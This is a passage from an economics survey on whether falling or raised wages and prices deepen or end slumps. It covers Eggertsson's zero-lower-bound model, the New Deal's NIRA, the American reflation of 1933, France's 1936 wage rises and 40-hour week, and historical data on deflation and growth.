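where h is the share of spending that goes on home goods, λ is the share of households with no savings, and c is how much those households consume compared with the average. If h is two-thirds, λ is 40 percent and c is three-quarters, the threshold is 20 percent. The result depends on a fixed exchange rate, slow-moving prices, households without savings and a preference for home goods. If any one of these is missing, flexible wages steady the economy.

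Kobielarz and Spallek then fitted a fuller model to southern Europe and simulated a fall in foreign demand. They compared an economy where 80 percent of wages stay fixed in a given quarter with one where only 50 percent do. With the more flexible wages, output initially fell about 10 percent further, and consumption fell almost twice as far. When they fitted the model to fifteen euro-area countries one at a time, output fell further with flexible wages in six, including Greece, Italy, Portugal and Latvia. The fall was 7.3 percent larger in Latvia and 10 percent smaller in Belgium. These simulated differences are modest, but they suggest that the advice to cut wages suits open economies with few hard-pressed households better than the countries that most often received it.

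### What stops a spiral

The simplest way to limit the fall in spending is to cut interest rates, if the central bank has room to do so. In the invented economy, a 10 percent pay cut with prices unchanged does no damage if cheaper borrowing raises other spending by a tenth. A central bank may manage this if its rate starts at 4 percent, but if the rate starts near zero, it needs other tools.

A central bank that has cut its interest rate to zero can still try to change what people expect. If they trust it to produce 2 percent inflation, a zero rate means a real rate of −2 percent. Eggertsson and Krugman suggest a higher inflation target, at least for a time, but warn that it works only if people expect the central bank to deliver the extra inflation even after the debt crisis has passed. Central bankers usually see preventing inflation as their job, so people may suspect that they will abandon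 the promise as soon as they can. Even partial success helps, because prices end up higher than they would have been, which makes debts lighter in real terms.

Sticky wages slow the fall in prices by keeping firms' costs from falling. DeLong and Summers (1986), in *The Changing Cyclical Variability of Economic Activity in the United States*, argued that prices had become more rigid and that this may have steadied the American economy by preventing destabilising deflations. But if prices fall anyway, sticky wages lead to layoffs, as Ohanian emphasises.

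DeLong and Summers also credited government budgets and easier private borrowing, which both grew after the Second World War and helped households keep spending through recessions. Unemployment benefits work this way. If the government in the invented economy borrows to replace half the pay of everyone who loses a job after the 10 percent pay cut, output falls to about 95 instead of 91.

Governments can also borrow to buy goods directly. Eggertsson and Krugman defend this against critics who say more debt cannot cure a slump that debt caused. They argue that it matters who owes the money. Households at their borrowing limit have to cut back, but a government below its limit can spend in their place and repay once they have recovered. The households that receive the money are also the most likely to spend it, so each dollar of public spending raises output more than it would in an economy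 without debts.

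## The case for raising wages first and the case for raising prices first

If falling wages and prices deepen a slump, pushing them back up should help to end it. A government can start with wages, by ordering or encouraging raises, or with prices, usually by creating money or devaluing the currency, and let the other follow.

### The high-wage doctrine

The argument for raising pay first predates the Depression. In 1914 the economist Hartley Withers wrote that a company's shareholders gain when workers at other companies get a raise, because those workers are its customers. But no company gains by going first. Suppose the chair factory is selling 700 chairs a month with seven-tenths of its staff, and it raises pay from $20 to $22 an hour. Its wage bill goes up by $5,600 a month. Even if the workers spend a twentieth of the raise on its chairs, it gets back only $280 in sales. Withers concluded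 that all firms would have to raise pay together, and that each would wait for the others. In the 1920s the New England businessman Edward Filene likewise argued that a legal minimum wage would benefit employers as well as workers.

*By Our Bootstraps* (Taylor and Selgin, 1999) traces how this high-wage doctrine spread. Henry Ford did most to popularise it. In 1914 he began paying $5 a day, more than twice the going rate. Within a year, staff turnover fell from 370 to 16 percent and profits rose by about 20 percent. Those gains fit a different theory, that good pay makes workers less likely to leave or slack off. Ford himself credited his workers' spending, and wrote in 1926 that "one's own employees ought to be one's own best customers".

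The slump of 1920–21 also turned many employers against pay cuts, though defenders of falling wages cite it as proof that such cuts work. A 1927 study by the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group, concluded that the cuts had paralysed the domestic market. Taylor and Selgin think the cuts were the remedy for the slump and that these employers mistook them for its cause.

The invented economy from the previous section shows the doctrine at its strongest. If pay rises by 10 percent and prices don't change, the labour share rises from 60 to 66 percent and output rises from 100 to 111. Owners' income falls only from 40 to about 38, because they sell more. The whole gain in output disappears if firms respond to thinner margins by cutting investment and other spending from 30 to 27.

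In 1933 the doctrine became law in the United States. The National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) had each industry draw up a code with minimum wages, maximum hours and the right to join a union. It exempted the codes from the antitrust laws, so firms could cooperate on prices. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen (2009), in *The New New Deal Fracas*, explain that many people then blamed the slump on overproduction. Firms with more goods than customers could buy were undercutting one another, then cutting pay and staff to survive. The codes were meant to stop firms selling below cost, share out the work through a shorter week and give workers more to spend.

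Firms needed higher prices to pay for the raises. With 700 orders and three workers in ten laid off, the chair factory makes a profit of $4,000 a month. Raising the wage to $22 turns that into a loss of $1,600, and the owner must charge $108 a chair to make $4,000 again. If all chair makers do the same, none loses customers to the others. But with pay up 10 percent and prices up 8 percent, workers' real wage rises by less than 2 percent, so the price rules cancelled much of the purchasing power workers gained from the pay rules.

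Keynes attacked the act in an open letter to Roosevelt at the end of 1933. He thought recovery had to come from more spending, which would raise output and prices together. Raising prices by restricting supply would reduce output, and he called the belief that it would help "a technical fallacy".

### Eggertsson's model

The act's planners also had an argument that did not depend on workers' purchasing power. In April 1933 the *New York Times* reported their hope that higher prices would encourage banks to lend money they were holding back while commodity prices kept falling. *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (Eggertsson 2006) turned this idea into a formal model.

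In the model the interest rate is at zero, and full employment would need a real rate of −3 percent a year. The slump has a one-in-ten chance of ending each quarter, so people expect it to last ten quarters. Eggertsson chose the other numbers to match 1932, when output was about 30 percent below normal and prices were falling by 10 percent a year. With those numbers the model reduces to two equations, in percent, with inflation measured per quarter:

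output gap = 9 × inflation − 7.5

inflation = 0.083 × (output gap + restriction)

The output gap is how far output is from normal. The first equation describes spending. Even with steady prices, the real interest rate is 0.75 points a quarter too high for ten quarters, which puts output 7.5 percent below normal. If prices are falling by 2.5 percent a quarter and people expect this to continue for nine more quarters, they postpone more spending, and the gap widens by another 22.5 percentage points. Three-quarters of the slump therefore comes from the expectation of falling prices.

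The second equation describes how firms set prices. Firms cut prices when sales are low and raise them when wages or profit margins go up. The restriction is the output the economy would lose under fully flexible prices because the codes let unions demand more pay and firms charge bigger markups.

When the codes take effect, firms charge more at any level of sales. People expect the codes to last as long as the slump, so they stop expecting prices to fall. The real interest rate drops from about 10 percent a year to slightly below zero, and households buy sooner. Higher sales then give firms less reason to cut prices, which raises expected inflation again.

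| Restriction | Inflation per year, rate stuck at zero | Output gap, rate stuck at zero | Output gap if the central bank can hold prices steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10% | −30% | 0% |
| 4% | −4.6% | −18% | −4% |
| 8.5% | +1.3% | −4.5% | −8.5% |

Eggertsson set the size of the largest restriction to match real wages, which were about 6 percent above trend during the recovery. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian had used the same wage data to reach the opposite conclusion, that the New Deal's support for cartels and unions caused about 60 percent of the gap between output and its trend. Their model has flexible prices and no lower bound, so its result resembles the last column.

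Eggertsson's result depends on the slump still being under way. If the natural rate had returned to normal by 1933, the codes would only have reduced output. The result also assumes people expect prices to hold steady once the slump ends. According to Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, the economist John Cochrane traced this kind of result to that assumption and argued against making it.

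Eggertsson's model does not support the high-wage doctrine. All its households are alike, so moving income from owners to workers would not change spending, and letting firms fix prices works as well as letting unions raise pay. His argument depends on rising prices, whereas the doctrine requires pay to rise faster than prices.

The same mechanism in reverse produces the paradox of toil, even when nobody is burdened by debt. *The Paradox of Toil* (Eggertsson, 2010) describes what happens when everyone suddenly wants to work more. One person who looks for extra shifts will probably find some, but when everyone looks, wages fall, firms cut prices, and people expect further cuts. Normally the central bank would cut its interest rate, and the extra work would get done. With the rate already at zero, the expected price cuts raise the real rate, so spending falls and firms need fewer workers. In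 the two equations above, a wish to work more that would normally raise output by 1 percent lowers it by about 3 percent.

The paradox implies that a temporary cut in labour taxes or the minimum wage could destroy jobs in a slump. Eggertsson acknowledged that some readers would see this as a flaw in the theory. If the desire to work more is permanent, employment could rise or fall, because people who expect a lasting increase in income may spend more now. *Supply-Side Policies and the Zero Lower Bound*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses this effect to argue for reforms that raise productivity or lower markups later.

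### Reflation

Fisher's cure, reflation, appeals most directly to people in debt. Reversing the whole fall in American consumer prices since 1929 would have meant raising them by about a third. In *Krugman vs. Eggertsson*, a 2009 post on his blog The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner notes that Fisher and his contemporary George Warren wanted to reflate by raising the dollar price of gold, and favored a much sharper devaluation than Keynes did.

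Suppose the price of a chair has fallen to $90 while pay has stayed at $20 an hour. The factory keeps $10 a chair after wages, so it must sell 90 chairs a month to cover a $900 loan payment. If reflation brings the price back to $100, the margin doubles and 45 chairs cover the payment. Orders that were barely worth filling become more profitable. If customers expect prices to keep rising, the real interest rate also falls.

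Workers who kept their jobs lose first, because an hour's pay buys 10 percent less of a chair than it did at $90. Their mortgages become easier to pay only when they win raises. But if orders return to 1,000 and the factory rehires everyone, its workers' combined pay buys 800 chairs a month, up from 622 in the slump. Workers as a group can buy more than they could in the slump once nearly eight in ten are working. Lenders and people on fixed money incomes also lose, though they had already gained from falling prices.

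### Changing what people expect

A central bank at the lower bound cannot raise prices by cutting its rate, so reflation depends on convincing people that prices will rise. Temin and Wigmore (1988) argue in *The End of One Big Deflation* that Roosevelt did this by abandoning the gold standard. They borrowed a theory from Thomas Sargent, who had studied how hyperinflations end. Sargent argued that expectations change when a government changes its policy regime, meaning the rule it follows, and that single measures have little effect.

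Under the gold standard, a government in trouble had to tighten money and balance its budget to protect the currency, so people had good reason to expect more deflation. The Federal Reserve bought bonds for a few months in 1932, and the Hoover administration set up an agency to lend to troubled banks. Temin and Wigmore think the public saw these steps as exceptions to that policy.

On 18 April 1933 Roosevelt banned private gold exports and backed a law that let him set the price of gold. By July the dollar had fallen by 30 to 45 percent against the currencies of most trading partners. The United States held a third of the world's gold and sold more abroad than it bought, so markets had not forced the devaluation. Senator Carter Glass called it "national repudiation", and Temin and Wigmore take his anger as a sign of how visible the change was.

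Temin and Wigmore also point to share prices, which doubled between March and July and moved with the dollar's exchange rate. This suggests that investors expected devaluation to raise profits, although the government introduced other New Deal measures in the same months. They count the NIRA as part of the new regime, but think it came too late to have started the recovery.

Later economists looked for ways to create such expectations without a crisis. *The Princeton School and the Zero Lower Bound* (Sumner, 2021) starts with Paul Krugman's 1998 work on Japan. Krugman argued that creating money does little at the lower bound if people expect the central bank to withdraw it later. He thought the bank has to "credibly promise to be irresponsible", that is, to let prices rise further than it normally would.

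Eggertsson and Michael Woodford suggested making this promise by targeting the price level. Suppose the target path starts at 100 and rises by 2 percent a year, but prices fall by 5 percent in the first year. An ordinary inflation target ignores the shortfall and aims for 2 percent from then on. A price-level target requires inflation of about 4.4 percent a year to return to the path over the next three years, so the further prices fall, the more inflation people should expect. Woodford later favoured a target path for nominal GDP, the total amount of money spent on a country's output. That target also calls for more stimulus when output drops but prices hold steady.

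Lars Svensson proposed devaluing the currency and then pegging it, as a visible commitment to higher prices. A central bank can weaken its currency by printing as much of it as buyers want. Krugman doubted in 2010 that this was easy, since Switzerland had bought huge amounts of foreign currency and still failed to hold down the franc. But the Swiss then kept the franc pegged to the euro for three and a half years from 2011. Sumner concludes that central banks can always create inflation by buying enough assets, but that they may be unwilling or politically unable to do so.

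### Does a raise add to total spending?

Sumner's case against forced raises starts from total money spending, which he thinks the central bank controls even when interest rates are at their lower bound. His Money Illusion post *Money and output (The musical chairs model)* compares a recession to a game of musical chairs. Hourly pay changes slowly, so when total spending falls there is too little money to employ everyone at the going wage, and some workers are left without jobs, like players without chairs.

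If people spend $1,000 billion a year and 60 percent goes to workers, employers can buy 30 billion hours of work at $20 an hour. If spending falls to $900 billion, they can buy 27 billion hours. If spending stays at $1,000 billion but the government raises pay to $22 an hour, they can buy only about 27.3 billion hours. The raise cuts hours nearly as much as the fall in spending does. Sumner adds in an Econlib post that a jump in the share of income going to capital could also raise unemployment, though he doubts that it has mattered much in American recessions since the Second World War.

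Taylor and Selgin make a similar argument with the equation

M × V = w × N + r × K

where M and V are again the stock of money and its speed of circulation, w × N is the wage bill, and r × K is what capital earns. A higher wage raises total spending only if it raises M or V. They see no reason for it to raise M, and they expect employers to pay for the raise by buying less equipment or hiring fewer people.

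The equation does not settle the matter, because V can change. If the chair maker pays the raise out of cash that would have sat in the bank, and the workers spend it, V goes up. It also goes up if people expect inflation and spend their money before it loses value, as in Eggertsson's model. Sumner replies that the model lets the central bank act only through its interest rate. In his view, if the central bank aims at a path for prices or spending and uses other tools to reach it, it will offset any rise in V, and the raise will only reduce hours. Eggertsson agrees that a commitment to inflate would work, so the case for raising wages first is strongest where the central bank can't or won't make that commitment.

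Papadimitriou and Hannsgen, writing for the Levy Economics Institute, defend New Deal labour policy on other grounds, arguing that it could not have done the damage Cole and Ohanian describe. Employers widely ignored the NIRA's labour rules, and boards with no labour members usually wrote the wage and hours codes. A few big firms also dominated many industries well before the act. In 1927, U.S. Steel made more than half of the country's steel rails. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen credit the recovery to public spending and jobs programmes. But if employers ignored the pay rules, those rules could not have added much to workers' spending either. Eggertsson's argument could still hold, since in his model price-fixing by firms is enough on its own.

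### Inflation from costs and inflation from demand

In Eggertsson's spending equation, expected inflation raises output by the same amount whatever causes it. Economists have tested this idea by studying events that raised costs while interest rates were near zero.

Wieland studied the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Inflation forecasts for that year rose by 0.3 percentage points and long-term interest rates fell, so real rates fell. Output still fell by 2 percent between the last quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011. This is a harsh test, since factories without power cannot produce more however much people want to buy. But Wieland also found that interruptions to oil supply reduced Japanese output at the lower bound. He also cites Bachmann, Berg and Sims, who found that consumers who expected above-average inflation were less willing to spend when rates were at zero.

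In *How Oil Shocks Propagate*, Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev (2026) measured how oil futures prices moved around announcements by OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and reached a different result. When news about supply raised the oil price by 10 percent, Japanese industrial production rose by about 1 percent after a year if interest rates were at the lower bound, and fell by more than 1 percent if they were not. The United States and Britain showed a similar pattern. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that Wieland's results differ because the supply interruptions he used barely moved the oil price.

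The evidence on productivity fits the model less well. *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?* (Garin, Lester and Sims, 2016) found that improvements in American productivity raised output more at the lower bound than in normal times, the opposite of what the model predicts. The improvements also lowered inflation more at the lower bound, as the model predicts.

The oil evidence suggests that inflation caused by rising costs can raise output when interest rates are stuck, but an order to raise wages differs from an oil shock in ways that could help or hurt. When oil becomes more expensive, an importing country pays more to foreigners, while a raise goes to local workers, who receive it before prices rise. But a raise also makes each worker more expensive to employ, and a firm that cannot pass on the cost may cut staff before anyone's expectations change.

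### Who pays

When wages go up first, employers bear the cost until they can raise their prices. The chair factory, which had $4,000 a month to spare before the raise, needs credit or savings to cover the $1,600 monthly loss. Weaker firms may close or lay people off, and the workers who lose their jobs then bear some of the cost too. When prices go up first, workers who kept their jobs can buy less until their wages catch up, which may take a long time if unemployment is high and unions are weak.

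Lenders lose in both cases once prices rise, but exporters do better under a devaluation. It makes their goods cheaper abroad, whereas a general wage increase under a fixed exchange rate raises their costs, and foreign competition may stop them from charging more.

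## What happened when wages or prices were raised: the United States in 1933 and France in 1936

In the 1930s the United States and France each tried both reflation and mandated wage increases, a few months apart, and their experience is the nearest thing to a test of the rival theories. The United States raised prices first, by devaluing the dollar in April 1933, and pushed up wages in August. France raised wages in June 1936, devalued in September, and then cut the working week without cutting weekly pay. Economists can trace what followed each step because monthly production figures survive for both countries.

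### The American boom of spring 1933

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1933 | Roosevelt takes office during a banking panic, closes all banks, and by 15 March reopens about half of them, which hold 90 percent of bank assets |
| 19 April | He announces that the dollar is leaving gold and asks Congress for powers to raise prices |
| 28 April | The Senate passes the Thomas amendment, which lets him cut the dollar's gold content and issue up to $3 billion in new notes |
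| 24–26 May | The government announces bond purchases by the Federal Reserve and plans to cancel contract clauses that promise payment in gold |
| 16 June | The NIRA becomes law |
| 19 June | Roosevelt refuses to stabilise the dollar |
| Late July | Officials tell reporters that inflation may not be necessary after all |
| 1 August | A national agreement on higher hourly pay and shorter hours takes effect |
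| August–November | Industrial production falls |
| 27 May 1935 | The Supreme Court strikes down the NIRA |
| August 1935 | Industrial production regains its July 1933 level |

*Recovery Spring, Faltering Fall* (Taylor and Neumann, 2016) reports that industrial production rose 57 percent between March and July 1933 and output of durable goods tripled. Part of the rise was a rebound from the banking panic, which had depressed production in March. But the stock of money barely grew, so people must have been spending the money they had much faster.

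Jalil and Rua (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Recovery from the Depression in 1933*, argue that people hurried to buy before prices went up. Nobody surveyed expected inflation at the time, so Jalil and Rua used press coverage as evidence. The number of articles mentioning inflation in five large newspapers rose from 340 in March to 1,247 in April. By the end of May, all five forecasting publications they read were forecasting higher prices.

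Jalil and Rua identified five days in 1933 when surprising news made inflation more likely: 19 April, 28 April, 24 May, 26 May and 19 June. On average, share prices rose about 5 percent and the dollar fell about 2 percent within a day of the news. However, they chose the days from newspapers' stock market columns, so they may have been more likely to pick days when shares jumped. They did not include the passage of the NIRA, because reporters did not describe the act as inflationary. This is some evidence against Eggertsson's view that the act helped by raising expected inflation, although people may have changed their forecasts gradually as its details emerged.

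Jalil and Rua estimated the effect on output with an equation that Ben Bernanke had used to explain industrial growth between 1919 and 1941. It predicts each month's growth from past growth, changes in the money supply, and bank and business failures. They added a marker for April to July 1933 and found that growth was about 7 percentage points a month higher than the equation predicted. Because fast growth in one month tends to carry over into the next, the extra growth adds up to about 50 percent over four months, or 88 percent of the recovery. When price changes replace changes in the money supply in the equation, the share drops to 48 percent.

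The marker captures the effect of anything unusual about those four months, not just expected inflation. Jalil and Rua point out that leaving gold did not usually produce a boom. In the League of Nations' figures, American production rose 69.5 percent in the four months after the country left gold, while production in thirteen other countries fell by 2.6 percent on average. Britain had the second-largest increase, at 9 percent. But the United States had also just reopened its banks, and Taylor and Neumann suggested in an early draft that this started the recovery before Roosevelt abandoned gold.

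Factories may also have made some goods in the spring, before wages rose, that they would otherwise have made in the autumn. In May *The Economist* reported that wholesalers were building up stocks before prices rose further, and in July it described the surge in industry as partly a response to expected increases in costs.

### Who gained from higher prices

*As farmers go, so goes the nation*, a 2019 summary by the American Economic Association, describes how devaluation also moved income to farmers. Crop prices rose by about 10 percent between 18 and 20 April 1933. The prices of livestock, which Americans traded little with other countries, and of cotton in England hardly changed, which suggests that the cheaper dollar caused the rise. By July, farmers' income from crops had nearly tripled and their total income had doubled.

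Farmers were likely to spend the money because many were deep in debt. Their mortgages came to 270 percent of their yearly income, and lenders were foreclosing on nearly 100 of every 1,000 mortgaged farms, compared with 13 of every 1,000 other mortgaged properties. *Recovery from the Great Depression* (Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, 2019) found that car sales grew faster in states and counties that depended more on the crops whose prices rose, and that heavy farm debt made the response stronger.

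To turn these local differences into a national figure, Hausman and colleagues had to assume how much more farmers spend out of extra income than other people do, who paid the higher prices, and how far the extra spending spread. Depending on these assumptions, the gain to farmers explains between 20 and 60 percent of the growth that spring. This share overlaps with Jalil and Rua's estimate, since their marker would pick up farmers' spending too.

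Irving Fisher had expected reflation to help by lightening debts, and for farmers it did. But Hausman and colleagues warn that the American experience of 1933 is a limited guide for other countries, because devaluation helped people who had large debts and spent much of any extra income. A country whose exporters are rich companies with spare cash could expect a smaller gain.

### The wage increase and the autumn slump

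The NIRA was slow to take effect because each industry had to negotiate its own code. Only four industries had approved codes within six weeks, so the government asked firms to sign the President's Reemployment Agreement in the meantime. According to Neumann and Taylor in *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal*, firms that signed generally had to pay at least 40 cents an hour, limit most workers to 35 hours a week and recognise their right to bargain collectively. In return, they could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and Roosevelt urged the public to buy only from firms that did.

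The two limits partly cancelled each other out for workers. Someone who had earned 30 cents an hour for 46 hours made $13.80 a week, and at 40 cents for 35 hours would make $14. But the employer's hourly labor cost rose by a third. The workers' total pay went up only if the firm hired people to make up the lost hours, as the government hoped. Neumann, Taylor and Fishback (2013), in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked*, conclude that work-sharing policies such as this one made changes in the working week unusually important in the 1930s.

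Economists disagree about whether employers complied. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen argued that they widely ignored the NIRA's labour rules, but Neumann and Taylor cite earlier work by Taylor that found high compliance with the Reemployment Agreement and clear effects on pay and hours. Scott Sumner writes in a 2016 Econlib post that hourly wages rose by more than 20 percent in the two months after July 1933, while nearly a quarter of workers were unemployed. The Cato Institute, following Hanes (2020), argues that New Deal labour policies made manufacturers with idle plants raise pay when they could have hired at the going rate.

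Industrial production fell from August to November and did not return to its July level for two years. Sumner blames the wage increase, which he thinks delayed the recovery by almost two years. He also identifies four other jumps in wages under the New Deal, each followed by a pause in growth.

The autumn of 1933 is a poor test of what raising wages does on its own, because the government also stopped promising inflation. On 31 July the *New York Times* reported that Roosevelt's advisers thought inflation unlikely, and by mid-August forecasters were beginning to doubt it. Temin and Wigmore think this change was the main reason the recovery stalled. Firms had also built up stocks in the spring, which would have reduced their orders. Price-fixing under the industry codes probably mattered less at first, since most industries did not have a code yet.

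Jalil and Rua mention a draft in which Taylor and Neumann found that output fell further between July and November in low-wage industries, where the 40-cent minimum required larger raises. This helps to separate these explanations, because fading hopes of inflation would have hurt low-wage and high-wage industries alike, unless the two also differed in some other way. The comparison suggests that the agreement reduced output, but it does not show how much of the national decline the agreement caused.

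### The New Deal's longer drag

Economists have also argued about whether the NIRA and the labour laws that followed it held back the recovery for the rest of the decade. Neumann and Taylor note that the two sides describe those years differently. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian call the recovery weak, while Eggertsson calls the 39 percent growth of 1933–37 the strongest of any four-year period in American peacetime. Both descriptions fit the data, because output grew fast from a very low level but stayed below its potential until the Second World War.

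Cole and Ohanian argue that linking price fixing to high wages "prevented normal recovery". Industries could fix prices if they also paid high wages, and unions had more power to demand those wages. In Cole and Ohanian's account, workers who kept their jobs in these industries did well, but firms sold less and hired fewer people than they would have under competition.

Neumann and Taylor divided the New Deal into six periods to test the effect of policy changes. For 11 industries, they predicted employment, hours, wages, prices and output from past behaviour, allowing for changes in government budgets and monetary policy. They then looked for months in which the industries departed sharply from these predictions, and found that some of the departures coincided with changes in the rules. They conclude that the bank reforms and devaluation of early 1933 helped the recovery and that the NIRA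 slowed it.

The end of the NIRA gives some support to this view. Manufacturing production rose by nearly 41 percent between June 1935, just after the Supreme Court struck down the act, and April 1937. Unemployment fell from about 20 percent to 12 percent. Congress had passed the National Labor Relations Act, which protected unions, in July 1935, but Neumann and Taylor (2012) argue that it had little effect at first because employers expected the Court to strike it down too. The Court upheld it in April 1937, and by May 1938 unemployment was above 20 percent again.

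The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labour rules, because the government and the Federal Reserve were also supporting spending in 1935 and 1936. Eggertsson could accept that ending the codes helped by then, because he defends them only as an emergency measure for a time when people expect prices to keep falling, and prices had stopped falling in 1933.

### France starts with wages

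*Supply-Side Policies in the Depression* (Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland, 2016) examines what happened in France from 1936. At the start of that year France was still on the gold standard, and its output had fallen by 15 percent since 1930. In May the Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties led by Léon Blum, won the parliamentary elections, and a wave of strikes followed. On 7 June the Matignon agreements raised private-sector pay by 7 to 15 percent. New laws then gave workers two weeks of paid holiday and cut the working week from 48 to 40 hours at the same weekly pay.

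Blum's government followed the high-wage doctrine. It expected workers to spend more, which would let factories run at higher volume and lower their costs. Prices would then fall, exports would rise, and France could avoid devaluing. Unlike Roosevelt, Blum did not try to raise prices generally, and in August he introduced price controls, which had little effect.

Cutting the week from 48 to 40 hours at the same pay raises the hourly wage by 20 percent. Together with the Matignon raises, this increased the cost of an hour's work by 28 to 38 percent, not counting the paid holidays. At the chair factory, the cost would rise from $20 an hour to between $25.68 and $27.60. Each chair takes four hours of work, so the labour for a chair that sells for $100 would cost at least $102.72.

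French prices rose. Higher prices and a cut in the central bank's interest rate drained France's gold reserves, and the government left the gold standard on 26 September 1936. By May 1937, a year after the election, real wages were up 21 percent measured against consumer prices but only 4 percent against wholesale prices.

| Period | Policy | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 1936 | Matignon raises and paid holidays, with strikes | Fell |
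| October 1936–June 1937 | Devaluation, with the 40-hour week spreading across industries | Rose 12% |
| July 1937–October 1938 | 40-hour week in force in almost every industry | Fell back to its level before devaluation |
| From November 1938 | 40-hour limit relaxed | Began to grow again |

Inflation in France was high enough to produce a boom in a model like Eggertsson's. The interest rate on short-term business loans hardly moved, but adjusted for the actual change in wholesale prices, it fell from about 3 percent in December 1935 to −46 percent in September 1937. People seem to have expected the inflation, since one French forecaster was already predicting in July 1936 that wholesale prices would rise by 15 to 20 percent.

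Cohen-Setton and colleagues compared France with 20 other countries in the two years after each left gold. Production generally grew faster where inflation rose more. France was the clearest exception, as its inflation rose by more than 60 percentage points but production fell.

### The 40-hour week, industry by industry

Many things changed in France in 1936, so Cohen-Setton and colleagues looked for a comparison that would isolate the effect of the shorter week. The government announced talks with almost every industry in June or August 1936, but the talks took different amounts of time. Steel mills and coal mines moved to 40 hours in November 1936, textile mills in January 1937, chemical plants in March and paper mills in April. In any month that winter, some industries had the 40-hour week and others did not yet have it.

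They used monthly data on 22 industries from about 1928 to 1939 and estimated

change in output = β × (change in the 40-hour rule) + industry's usual growth + growth common to all industries that month

Output is in logarithms, so changes in it are roughly percentage changes. The rule switches on when an industry adopts the shorter week, and β measures how much more or less its output then changes than other industries' output. The common term removes anything that affected all industries equally, such as devaluation or fear of war.

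An industry's output dropped by about 5 percent in the month it adopted the 40-hour week. In most versions of the test, the total loss over the following year was between about 5 and 15 percent. Industries that were about to adopt it showed no unusual decline beforehand, so the government does not seem to have started with industries that were already failing. When the researchers combined closely related industries, the immediate drop was between 3.5 and 5 percent, with weaker statistical support.

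The evidence on prices is less firm. In 12 industries, prices rose by 5 to 6 percent when the shorter week began, but the effect shrank to about 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the common monthly term. Many of the recorded prices hardly moved for months, so the data may not be good enough to settle the question.

A comparison between industries cannot detect a gain that all of them share. If the shorter week raised expected inflation and made everyone spend more, steel and chemicals would both have benefited, but the test's monthly term, which absorbs changes common to all industries, would have hidden the gain. Cohen-Setton and colleagues therefore repeated the test without that term and still found that the shorter week lowered output by about 5 percent. In the same version, devaluation raised output by 8 to 10 percent.

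They also built a model of the French economy like Eggertsson's, with a fixed interest rate and 22 industries, and adjusted it until a shorter work week cut an industry's output by 4.5 percent relative to the others. The model matched that figure only if firms changed prices every four months on average, which is frequent for such models. When prices change that often, higher costs produce very high expected inflation, and real interest rates collapse. As a result, total output in the model rises by 150 percent when the government announces the law.

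An earlier version of the study predicted a boom of 20 percent or more, so its size depends heavily on the model's design. French output did not grow by anything close to either figure. The model still predicted that output would at least double when the researchers assumed sticky wages, and it still predicted a large boom when they started it in a deep recession. The predicted boom was larger if people expected the 40-hour week to last longer.

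### Other explanations for the French stagnation

Fear of war could have discouraged spending, but Belgium and the Netherlands, which were also close to Germany, grew strongly after devaluing in 1935 and 1936. Others blame capital flight and a loss of business confidence, but French business investment rose by 43 percent between 1935 and 1937, and capital flight would have pushed the franc down, which helps exporters. Strikes and disorder in the factories may have contributed, but they do not explain why production rose for nine months and then fell. Nor do they reconcile the model with the evidence, since strikes raise costs, which according to the model should have produced another boom.

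Cohen-Setton and colleagues note that the model may be wrong to assume that firms always produce as much as customers want to buy at the posted price. They dropped this assumption in a 2015 version of the study. In that version, firms stop hiring when an hour of work costs more than the value of what it produces, even if customers want to buy more. At the chair factory, an hour of work produces a quarter of a chair, worth $25. After the Matignon raises, that hour would cost $21.40 to $23, and the factory would still profit from expanding. After the cut in hours, it would cost more than $25, and the factory would turn away orders until the price of a chair rose.

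This would explain why devaluation worked in the autumn of 1936, when the Matignon raises were already in force, and stopped working once the 40-hour week had spread. But the French evidence does not show that the wage cost was the reason. A 40-hour limit also reduces the supply of skilled labor, and French industry was already complaining of a shortage of skilled workers in October 1936. A factory that runs out of toolmakers cannot produce more even if their pay stays the same. Average hours fell by about 12 percent and output by less, so firms made up part of the lost time by hiring or by getting more from each hour.

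The case against mandated raises alone is weaker than the case against shorter hours, because the Matignon raises took effect everywhere at about the same time, leaving no unaffected industries for comparison. Production fell in the summer of 1936, but the mass strikes and first paid holidays that summer could also explain the fall.

American and French real wages also rose by similar amounts. In the year after March 1933, American real hourly pay rose 16 percent measured against consumer prices and did not change measured against wholesale prices. The French figures were 21 and 4 percent. Yet at the end of those twelve months, American production was still far above its March 1933 level. The differences in real wages are too small to explain on their own why the two countries fared so differently.

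Sumner thinks the French study supports his view that a forced raise cuts hours for any given level of total spending. The French figures fit this, though total spending in France was rising quickly at the time. Wieland also found that inflation caused by rising costs after the Japanese earthquake did not help output, while Miyamoto and colleagues found that inflation caused by rising oil prices did help when interest rates were at the lower bound. None of this contradicts Roulleau-Pasdeloup and Zhutova's result for Hoover's appeals, which concerned preventing pay cuts while prices were falling. Keeping pay from falling does not raise a firm's current wage bill, whereas the French measures raised the cost of every hour worked by more than a quarter.

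## When falling prices have and have not led to a slump

Most theories of falling wages and prices grew out of the 1930s, when deflation came with mass unemployment. In other periods, prices have fallen for years without a slump. Economists have compared prices and growth over more than a century to find out how often deflation turns into a spiral.

### The long-run record

Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, studied 17 countries over more than 100 years. They found a link between deflation and depression in the 1930s and virtually none in the rest of the data.

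The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, later published a larger study, *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015). It uses yearly figures for 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. With each country's years counted separately, consumer prices rose in 3,024 years and fell in 663. The table gives average growth in output per head.

| Period | Years of rising prices | Years of falling prices |
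|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1920–28 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 1929–38 | 3.5% | −0.8% |
| 1947–2013 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Whole sample | 2.7% | 1.5% |

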